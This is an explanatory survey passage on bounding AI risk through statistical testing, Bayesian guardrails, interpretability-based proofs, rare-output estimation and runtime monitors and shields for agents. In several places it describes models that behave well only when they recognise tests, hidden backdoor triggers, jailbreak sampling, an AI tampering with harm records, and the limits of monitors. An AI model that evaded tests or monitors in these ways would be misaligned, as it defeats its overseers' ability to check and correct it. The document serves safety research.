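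*C-SafeGen* (2026) applies the same approach to harmful output, calculating an upper limit on the safety risk of generated text that holds with a chosen probability. It can also certify several settings of the system at once while controlling the chance of wrongly approving any of them.

However, the guarantee holds only on average across questions. If 80% of questions are easy and the system always gets them right, it can be wrong on half of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each kind of question is generally impossible with finite data. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the scores to the prompt, which makes the guarantee more even across prompts.

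The method also depends on a score that can detect errors, and many tasks lack a good one. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), one standard technique achieved 51 certifications at strict error limits, 47 of them for producing JSON, a rigid data format. For the other tasks, which included question answering and classification, it achieved almost none at error limits of 10% or below.

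### When the test isn't a fair sample

All these guarantees assume that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will face in use. For example, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) limits how many attacks an AI filter misses, assuming that the test attacks are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones. Real attackers break this assumption because they look at what the filter blocks and try something else.

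Conditions can change even if nobody is attacking the system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so a good record from the early years might no longer apply. They expect powerful AI to make this problem worse, because using it will create situations that no test covered.

An attacker can also look for the system's weakest point, which an average hides. *Lumos* (2025) measured how often two small models stayed safe on ten prompts combined with sampled jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. For one model, Qwen3-4B, the lower and upper bounds on the chance of a safe answer averaged 52% and 76% across the prompts. On three prompts the chance was at most 21%, and an attacker would use those three. Even at a failure rate of 3 in a million, an attacker who can make a million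 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Hidden backdoors are an extreme case. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that someone can build one into a model so that it is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. If the trigger is a random string of 64 bits, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. The measured failure rate is then correct for ordinary users, but the person who knows the trigger can make the model fail every time.

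Rare catastrophes are difficult to test for, for a similar reason. Suppose one task in a million gives an AI agent a real opportunity to cause a disaster. A million clean trials contain about one such task, and one clean result on such a task supports only the claim that the agent misuses less than 95% of its opportunities. Evaluators can create more opportunities, but the disaster won't be real, and the agent may notice.

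Clean test results are weaker evidence of safety if a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and never misbehaves in those. A million clean trials then include only 10,000 informative ones, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real use rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the trials give no bound, and neither more trials nor a better theorem about sampling would help. The test results don't show which case applies, because a safe model and an unsafe one that recognises every test produce the same clean record.

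### Ways to get more from testing

Testers can concentrate on the cases most likely to go wrong. If dangerous requests make up 1% of real use, and a million trials drawn only from them produce no failures, testers can bound these requests' contribution to the overall failure rate at 3 in 100 million. This is a hundred times tighter than the bound from sampling all requests, provided that testers know which requests are dangerous and have good reason to trust the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend adversarial testing and simulations with randomly varied conditions, which need weaker assumptions about future use. But we may learn little from human attackers about what a more capable AI attacker could do, and a model may more easily recognise contrived situations as tests.

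Another option is to deploy a system for a short period and extend it if nothing goes wrong. Because this is real use, the model has no test to recognise. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem with this idea, which is that developers should be confident before they deploy, but only large-scale deployment can provide the data to justify that confidence. Bishop and colleagues proposed a method for limiting the risk during this process. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) summarises their argument that this gradual approach, called confidence bootstrapping, is inevitable.

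Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 91% chance of running another 100 without one, even without prior knowledge. Each short extension therefore looks reasonable, but the risks accumulate. The chance of continuing to a billion hours without a failure is one in a million. Prior evidence can improve these odds a lot, but without it, gradual deployment makes sense only if people can survive the first failure and learn from it.

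Short deployments are a better fallback when a proof is late than when proving has stalled, because the system only has to remain safe until a proof replaces the measurements. If the system has run for two years without failing and the proof will take another six months, the formula gives an 80% chance of no failure in those six months. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but not for a system that could cause a pandemic.

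The third option is to rely on statistical bounds only where failures do little harm or something else limits the damage. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s never assumed that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can establish this rate with about 30,000 failure-free trials. Engineers can then add separate safety mechanisms, but they can't simply multiply the failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs often failed together, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. Two language models trained on much the same text may also share weaknesses.

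For many everyday uses, a measured rate is enough. If a customer-service model wrongly refunds £50 in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, the expected loss is below 5p per conversation, and 3,000 trials without a wrong refund can establish this. The company also has to keep the model to that job. If the model can send emails or run code, a mistake can do more damage than a wrong refund, so the statistical bound works best alongside a verified runtime that lets the model access only the refund system.

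## Probability bounds computed from a model

People can calculate the chance of harm instead of counting failures in tests. Some researchers do this from a description of the world, by working out what an action would probably do. Others study the AI's weights for signs of behaviour too rare to appear in any test.

The argument for relying on such calculations is that even a proof about an uncertain system, such as a power grid, would only bound the probability of harm. Operators therefore lose little by working without a prover if they can calculate a trustworthy bound. They can also calculate a bound for each action separately, which is easier than showing that a system behaves well in every possible situation.

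### The most pessimistic plausible theory

In their 2024 paper on Bayesian oracles, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule the expert who correctly foresees a disaster. If it always follows whoever predicts the most harm, it can't underestimate the danger, but one expert with an implausible theory can veto everything. The paper's method therefore follows the most pessimistic expert among those whose theories are still plausible.

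Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes raising the pressure in an old pipe, and the operators block any action with more than a 1% chance of a burst. They consider two theories, that the pipe is sound and has a 0.1% chance of bursting, or that it is corroded and has a 20% chance. They start out 90% sure that it is sound. They can run a test that a sound pipe always passes and a corroded pipe passes half the time, so each pass halves the odds of corrosion.

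| Tests passed | Probability of corrosion | Average burst risk | Risk under the most pessimistic plausible theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.09% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.70% | 0.64% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.69% | 0.24% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 0.17% | 0.1% |

An operator who relies on the average allows the higher pressure after two passed tests, but a corroded pipe passes two tests 25% of the time. The cautious rule requires five passed tests, which lowers that chance to 3%.

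Which theories count as plausible depends on a number α, here 0.4%. The operators rank the theories by current probability, highest first, and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Corrosion drops out at the fifth test because its probability, 0.35%, is less than 0.4%.

The theorem requires that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability p above zero, that the list is finite or at least countable, and that the probabilities are exact. Choose an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails, and set α below δ · p. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for every action:

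P(harm | action, true theory, data) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, theory, data) among the plausible theories.

The proof uses the same kind of argument as the supermartingale certificates for random systems. One divided by the true theory's current probability doesn't grow on average. The chance that this probability ever falls below δ times the theory's prior is therefore at most δ, and as long as it stays above that level, the theory remains on the plausible list. In the example, δ is 5% and each theory's prior is at least 10%, so α has to be below 0.5%.

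Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for data that are independent draws from a fixed source. Their method multiplies each theory's current probability by the harm it predicts, then uses the harm predicted by the theory with the highest product as the limit. Given enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, so any theory with a higher product must predict more harm, which makes the limit safe. But the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an AI's own actions usually change the data it sees.

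The choice of δ matters because a δ of 5% allows up to a 5% chance that the operators have discarded the truth, in which case their 1% threshold guarantees nothing. For a guarantee that fails at most one time in a million, they would need α below one in ten million and 21 passed tests instead of five. That is practical for a pipe, but it would be much harder if each test took a year.

### The exploding slot machines

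Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten features that are on or off, and its average payout is the number of its "on" features that appear on a hidden list. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. The AI tends to choose machines that it expects to pay well. If a payout exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The limit is about what the best machine pays on average, so profit and safety conflict.

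The experiment compared several guardrails over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting. One guardrail used the true list, which a real guardrail would not have. With a strict threshold, it avoided nearly all explosions. When it allowed a 10% risk per turn, explosions were common, since a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion. A guardrail that used the average risk also prevented explosions at strict thresholds but often failed at looser ones. The cautious rule's results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the rule rarely blocked anything, and when α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the AI survived but earned little. In between, it did about as well as the guardrail that used the average risk.

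Each list starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee. The values of α at which the AI could earn a reasonable amount therefore seem to lie mostly outside the theorem's range. For actions with a true risk of 50%, large values of α usually led to an underestimate of the risk.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because even a very large dataset may be consistent with some simple theory that classifies harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to rule out such theories.

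### Scientist AI in 2026

Nobody can list every theory of the world and calculate its probability exactly. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, wants to train a neural network to approximate the result of that calculation. Its planned Scientist AI would combine a generator of ideas with a neutral estimator that evaluates them.

In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues describe a system whose training data keep "someone claimed X" apart from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. A Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. For hard questions, an Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor assesses each one, and the system then averages over them. As a guardrail, the Predictor estimates how likely a particular harm is if the system acts and if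 it does nothing. The system does not act if acting would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, an increase in the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 raises the log-odds by about 2.3.

This design is less cautious than the 2024 theorem, which uses the most pessimistic plausible theory. The Predictor instead estimates risk by averaging over theories, with a margin for error, so one far-fetched theory can no longer rule out every action. In the pipe example, the average corresponds to the column that allowed the higher pressure after two tests.

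The new theorem is about whether training could produce a Predictor that misleads people on purpose:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those picked at random before training with a similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

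Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many false reassurances that fit together. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. For instance, developers may not train it on the results of its own deployment or use those results to choose between versions. These arguments are plausible but aren't based on measurements of a trained system. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from a single ordinary error, such as judging one dangerous pathogen design harmless, or from misuse, hostile inputs, interactions between several Predictors, or AI agents that people build on top.

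LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its argument rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. LawZero has proposed experiments to test those assumptions. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources that LawZero will use to train and evaluate the core components at scale. The guardrail is therefore still in development, and companies cannot install it today.

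### Short proofs about a small transformer

A guardrail of this kind treats the AI that proposes the actions as a black box. Researchers who instead look inside a network can sometimes prove a limit on its failure rate, and understanding how the network works makes the proof much shorter.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the networks got 99.92% right on average. The team then worked out that each network finds the largest number by giving any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copying whatever it attends to.

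This knowledge makes most of the checking unnecessary. If a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. Shorter proofs go further by replacing parts of the network with simple approximations and assuming the worst about whatever the approximations leave out. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

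| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Upper limit on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Use the network's overall structure | 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Also use how it compares and copies numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| The same, without one refinement of the worst-case estimate | 2 million | 34.9% | 65.1% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first. Its accuracy figure also looks good, but its upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 60 times the true rate, and failures matter most for safety. Within each type of proof, the bound tended to be tighter when the team's description matched the network more closely.

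The main obstacle to a useful bound is that small errors compound. Suppose a description leaves 100 numbers unexplained, and each shifts the result up or down by 1. If the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is typically around 10. But unless a proof can rule out that all the shifts go the same way, it has to allow for a total of 100. In a network with many layers, such allowances soon make the bound useless.

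An automated prover could try many more strategies than a human team, but it can't find a short proof that doesn't exist. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why a network's random errors don't accumulate. If they are right, no prover will solve this problem. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of neural networks, since a good explanation gives a tight bound with little work. Compact proofs are useful for this even if they never scale to large models.

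### Heuristic arguments

If the errors are probably unrelated, one can assume they are until there is reason to think otherwise. Gross and colleagues suggest this approach, and it is the basis of the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project. ARC uses the term "heuristic argument" for reasoning that deduces an estimate from the structure of a system, as a proof would, but fills the gaps with default assumptions such as independence.

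Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the separate chances takes about three million samples, whereas measuring the combined chance directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If one hidden cause brings about all three, the true chance is one in a million and the estimate is a trillion times too low. ARC conjectures that such a coincidence always has a structural explanation, which someone can find and give to the estimator as advice. The explanation may be as large as the network and unreadable for humans, in which case an algorithm would have to use it.

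The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants its estimators to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this by estimating how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose 540 of the first 1,000 you check do. A pollster would estimate 54% for the whole range. A mechanistic estimator starts from 50%, treats the numbers as unrelated, and changes its estimate only for the 1,000 it checked, which gives 50.000004%. Treating the numbers as unrelated works well here, because the Riemann hypothesis implies that the true share is very close to half.

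This caution is valuable if a model may be trying to deceive its testers. A thousand good answers from such a model don't show that the next one will be safe, and a mechanistic estimator would not use them as evidence about other cases. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate, without having to observe a catastrophe.

The structure in a finished network could be impossible to find, however. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. ARC therefore wants to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms. ARC acknowledges in the post that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such structure into advice, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. ARC has also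 spent little time on what the model should be aligned to, and doesn't expect to be able to test its ideas about that for years.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a more specific doubt about whether an explanation, which has limited room, would include a model's hidden scheming. The scheming may make no difference to the model's performance in training, and it is unclear what would lead the explanation to include it but leave out countless other details that also make no difference. In a later comment there, someone who has since returned to ARC reports much clearer answers in 2026 than a year earlier. In *Returning to ARC*, the new executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet", which seems fair.

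### Estimating rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) comes closest to a practical test of these ideas. It compares estimation methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as Python code or Spanish words. For each kind, they picked 256 tokens that a model rarely outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They determined the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would almost never produce the token.

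Two of the methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the rare output and then corrects for how much more common the search made them. For example, if a search makes certain inputs 10,000 times more common than normal and 1% of these trigger the output, the true rate is about one in a million. The other two methods extrapolate from the network's activations, its internal values as it runs. The better of these splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, assumes the parts are also independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

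Importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolation with artificial samples. The other extrapolation method barely beat a constant guess. But importance sampling works only if its search finds inputs that produce the output in question. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The input that triggers a hidden backdoor is similarly hard to find, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation even though it performed worse.

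The ranking now looks less clear. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Estimates from the artificial samples were never zero but were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

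Parulekar and Liu added a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter cut-off. If a tenth survive at each of eight stages, the estimate is one in 100 million. The estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token, and some were far too low, especially for text made of hexadecimal characters. The new method does better than the artificial samples, or about as well, if overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, but the artificial samples do better if underestimates are much worse, because they tend to give estimates that are too high.

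For safety, underestimates are usually worse than overestimates. But a method whose estimates are usually too high doesn't give an upper limit, because users can't tell which estimates are too low. They could multiply every estimate by a safety factor, but to choose the factor they need cases where the true probability is known, which exist only for small models and for probabilities that brute force can measure. The experiments also involve single tokens, whereas a real catastrophe would probably take an AI agent many steps.

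*Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, explains that ARC has moved to simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain, untrained networks with random weights. Their algorithm calculates how the averages, spread and more complex statistics of the signals change from layer to layer, without running any input through the network. They proved that, under some technical conditions, this takes less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy if a network of fixed depth is wide enough.

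In experiments with four hidden layers, the best algorithms were around 10 to 100 times more efficient than sampling. Using as much computing power as 5,695 sampling runs, the algorithm estimated the probabilities of rare events, about one in 570,000, with an error of under 30%. But with eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

So far, the method works on random networks that nobody would deploy. Large language models are trained and much deeper. Wu and colleagues think handling trained networks will probably require access to the training process, and they call this a key challenge. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

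### When the calculation goes wrong

The Bayesian limit fails most badly if the true theory isn't on the list. Suppose the pipe is sound but has a worn joint that the test doesn't examine, and the joint gives way 30% of the time at high pressure. The pipe passes every test, so the operators grow more confident that it is sound, and after five tests their limit on the risk is 0.1%. The true risk is 300 times higher, and further tests would only make them more confident in the wrong theory. When the true theory is missing, the probabilities tend towards whichever listed theory best predicts the data, which may be wrong about harm.

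Adding more theories helps, but each theory then starts with a smaller share of the probability, so α has to be smaller and more theories can block an action. A better prover wouldn't help, because the problem is that nobody thought of the joint.

The method does address one subtle version of this problem. The theories "harm happened" and "somebody recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate. An AI might prefer the second theory, since tampering with the records would then count as success. But the data can't separate the two theories until the records become inaccurate, so with a small enough α, both very probably stay on the plausible list. The guardrail can therefore block the first tampering attempt if the true theory treats tampering as harmful. If an attempt succeeds anyway, the false records become evidence for the wrong theory.

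Approximate inference can also make the limit wrong, and the cautious rule is surprisingly sensitive to such errors. After four tests, the exact probability of corrosion is 0.69%. If a neural network estimates it at 0.3%, corrosion falls off the list and the limit drops from 20% to 0.1%. The same mistake lowers the average risk only from 0.24% to 0.16%. The limit can also drop too low if a search misses the most pessimistic theory. Bengio and colleagues worry that the AI proposing the actions could learn to look for such mistakes, in which case even very rare errors would matter.

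### Which of these are guarantees

The founding paper on guaranteed-safe AI doesn't require a formal proof, so some of these methods can qualify. On its scale of verifiers, they come out roughly as follows:

| Method | What holds if its assumptions are true | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian limit, calculated exactly | The true risk is below the limit, with a chosen probability | 9 |
| Bayesian limit or Scientist AI guardrail, estimated by a neural network | The estimate approaches the exact calculation as computing power grows | 6 or 7 |
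| Compact proof | The network is at least this accurate on the stated inputs | 9 |
| Importance sampling guided by a network's internals | The estimate approaches the truth with unlimited samples | 7 |
| Heuristic estimate | The estimate is close for typical random networks, with no promise about a particular trained one | 0 |

Levels 6 and 7 satisfy the paper's definition, though they don't count as strong. Heuristic estimates fall outside it. If a heuristic estimate wrongly assumes independence, it can stay wrong however many samples are taken. This is a problem because heuristic estimates are also the ones that might detect a failure that no search can trigger.

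A compact proof about picking the largest of four numbers reaches level 9 but has no practical use. An exact Bayesian bound is more useful where engineers can list the ways something might fail, as they can for a pipe, and it would remain available if automated proving stalled permanently. Nobody has such a list for a large language model. If automated proving is merely late, an estimated bound could block some dangerous actions in the meantime, provided operators don't treat it as a proof.

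## Runtime monitors, shields and backup controllers

If operators can specify unacceptable actions in advance, a program can check each action against their rules while the system runs and block any that break them. Unlike the Bayesian filter, it doesn't have to estimate the probability of harm. The argument for this approach is that blocking a bad action is much easier than proving that a system will never propose one. For example, a program can stop a language model from selling a car for $1 by checking the price, whereas a proof that the model would never try to make that sale would have to cover billions of weights and every possible conversation.

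In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) argues that every action an AI agent proposes should be blocked until a checker has established that it is safe. This reverses the presumption of innocence, which courts apply because convicting an innocent person does more damage than letting a guilty one go. Meijer reverses it for agents because allowing an unsafe action does more damage than blocking a safe one, since the agent can easily write a new plan.

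### A complex controller with a simple backup

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to use unverifiable software by pairing it with simple, verified software. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have a bubble sort, which is slow but proven correct, and a much faster program that is too complicated to verify. The fast program works through an interface that lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. When it finishes, a verified check tests whether the items are in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the bubble sort runs instead.

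The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could replace it. The fast program is worth using because the check needs 999,999 comparisons for a million items, while a bubble sort can need about 500 billion.

Flying an aircraft is harder than sorting because there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's Simplex design instead checks the state that the command would lead to. A complex controller proposes commands, and a simple trusted controller serves as a backup. Before each command, a switching rule checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable afterwards. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. Crenshaw (2008) describes the combination as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex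 one.

The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight software is new and sophisticated, but its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the plane within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha's other example is a morphine pump that patients operate themselves after surgery. Nobody can verify what a patient will do, so the pump has to be safe regardless, for instance by refusing a dose that comes too soon after the last.

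Engineers still have to prove that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the switching rule, that the simple controller always gets to run in time, and that it works despite the faults they expect. These proofs are about small components, so people can do them by hand if automated provers stall. Dalrymple's gatekeeper with a trusted backup is a version of the same design.

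The design also needs a simple program that can do the essential part of the job. Engineers know how to build one for an aircraft or a pump, but nobody has a simple, verified program that can write a legal brief. When a language model's output fails a check, the only backup is usually to do nothing or call a person.

### Computing a shield on a small grid

A switching rule depends on knowing which states the system can still recover from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes these states by treating safety as a game. The system chooses actions, the environment responds in any way the model allows, and the system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. A shield lets through only the actions that are certain to keep the system in a winning position.

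Suppose a robot works on a platform with three rows and four columns, and there is a drop beyond column 4. Each turn, it moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Row 1 is behind a wall. In rows 2 and 3, a gust of wind may then push the robot up to two cells to the right. The algorithm starts with all 12 cells and removes the hopeless ones:

1. In row 3, column 4, every move ends in a place where a gust can blow the robot over the edge. The algorithm removes this cell.
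2. In row 3, column 3, the robot can step left to column 2, where no gust is strong enough to blow it off the platform. But a gust can carry it to column 4, which the algorithm has just removed, and every other move risks an immediate fall. The algorithm removes this cell too.
3. From each of the other ten cells, at least one move is certain to end in one of those ten. The algorithm stops.

The shield then allows these moves:

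| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (sheltered) | stay, right, down | stay, left, right, down | stay, left, right | stay, left |
| Row 2 (windy) | stay, right, up | stay, left, up | left, up | up |
| Row 3 (windy) | up | up | no safe move | no safe move |

The winning region W is the largest set of safe states in which every state s has an action a that keeps next(s, a, e) in W for every environment response e. In state s, the shield allows exactly the actions that meet this condition.

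A monitor that blocked only moves with an immediate risk of falling would let the robot wait in row 3, column 2. A gust could then push it to column 4, where it has no safe move left. The shield also accounts for later risks, so it makes the robot leave row 3 at once. But it bars a robot that starts in row 1 or 2 from ever entering row 3, even on a calm day, so the robot can't fetch a parcel from there.

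Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it may shut again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. After the valve shuts, the tank can lose 3 litres before it may open again, so when the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level is at least 4 litres. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

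Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that a shield of this kind interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation, whatever the system did next. The shield can either give the AI a list of allowed actions or replace any forbidden action the AI chooses. Replacement works even for a finished AI that was not designed for a shield.

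Computing a shield requires only the specification and a model of the AI's surroundings, so the size of the AI makes no difference. This is the main attraction of shields for guaranteed-safe AI, since they can be used with networks far too large to verify. The computation becomes difficult when the surroundings have many possible states. A system with ten measurements that can each take 100 values has 10²⁰ states, too many to list. Barrier functions can define a safe region without listing its states, but they have the size limits described in the section on certificates.

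### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules can't be enforced by any monitor, however fast or well built. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. These monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations show up within a finite part of a single run.

A runtime monitor can enforce the rule "Send no messages after reading a file", for example. It only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if so, halt the program the next time it tries to send a message.

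A monitor cannot detect that a promise about an eventual outcome has been broken. If the rule is that every customer who pays eventually gets the service, a seller who has not yet provided it might still do so. After the seller takes the money, the monitor can block them from doing anything except provide the service, but they can still do nothing.

Adding a deadline to a requirement lets a monitor detect a violation, but halting the program may not prevent one. If nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource, halting doesn't help because time keeps passing. The monitor can enforce a limit of ten program steps instead, because a halted program takes no more steps.

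Monitors also can't enforce rules that compare different runs. Suppose an AI assistant knows whether two companies will merge, and it schedules a meeting for ten o'clock if they will and for eleven if they won't. Either invitation looks harmless on its own, and detecting the leak requires knowing what the assistant would have done if the secret had been different. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks, such as forbidding all messages after the assistant has seen the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages.

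This matters for AI because one of the main worries about advanced models is that they may behave differently when they think someone is watching. Ruling that out requires comparing two runs, so a monitor that sees only one can't enforce it. The monitor can still block particular harmful actions in either run.

Schneider's monitors can halt any step that would violate the policy. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes between actions that a monitor can prevent and actions that it can only observe, and works out how this changes which policies can be enforced. In the grid, the shield can only observe the wind, so it has to protect the robot before a gust comes. It can do this only because it has a model of how strong gusts can be.

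In practice, a monitor also has to observe every relevant action, and the program it watches must not be able to change it. Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some obvious and others buried deep inside. Engineers can prove the monitor's own code correct, but the proof won't reveal any way of sending messages that they overlooked.

### From simple games to language-model agents

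Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on AI systems that learn by trial and error, and the shields worked as expected. They computed a shield for a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs in two seconds. In a driving simulation, the shielded learner never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without hurting performance.

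On a larger grid with a moving opponent, the robot found the best route only when it could submit three ranked choices and wasn't punished for the ones the shield rejected. A learner trained this way can come to rely on its shield, so operators have to leave the shield in place after training.

These were small environments with known rules. Language-model agents send emails, run code and change customer records, and nobody has a complete model of what those actions can lead to. Most current systems that protect these agents therefore enforce written rules instead of computing a winning region.

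*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a verified family member, the program asks the user to confirm. In tests with a simulated household robot, the agent carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions without the rules, depending on the type of hazard. With them, it carried out none, but it also completed slightly fewer safe tasks (54.3% compared with 58.6%). Checking the rules took milliseconds.

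For agents that write and run code, the rules caught over 90% of the risky programs. However, people had written these rules from descriptions of the same 25 types of risk in the test, so the result is little evidence of how well the rules would catch risks that nobody has described. Of the 333 programs the rules flagged, 58 turned out to be harmless. If one alarm in six is false, users may start to approve requests without reading them.

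Writing rules takes work, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, compared with all eight for the human-written rules. Some were too narrow, such as a rule that protected only the system files in its examples. Others were far too broad, such as a rule meant to prevent dangerous spills that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

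A simpler option is to put the rules in the agent's instructions and rely on it to obey them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) measured how well this works in 300 risky cases. Violations fell from 286 to 122, but the effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the rules in 25% of its cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

Several systems enforce rules from outside the agent. *ActPlane* (2026) works at the operating system level, so it can block access to a file whichever program the agent uses. An AI writes the rules for each task before the agent starts, and the agent can't weaken them later. *NOMOS* (2026) translates a company's written policies into checks on the agent's tools, and a program verifies those checks in advance. *Soteria* (2026) has the agent make a plan, verifies it against the rules, and then monitors each step as the agent carries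 it out.

| System | Test | Violations | Effect on the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ActPlane* | 361 tasks that ask for something unsafe, such as leaking passwords | Unsafe outcomes fell from 106 to 28 | Not a useful measure, since completing the task means doing harm |
| *NOMOS* | 456 simulations each with and without the checks | Fell from 188 to 40 | In retail, no fall in tasks completed without a violation |
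| *Soteria* | Simulated airline customer service | None in five runs | 51% of tasks completed within the rules with three planning retries, 60% with eight |

Monitoring again took very little time compared with the model's reasoning. Most of the delay comes from replanning after a rejection, although blocking a mistake early can save the agent a long attempt to repair it.

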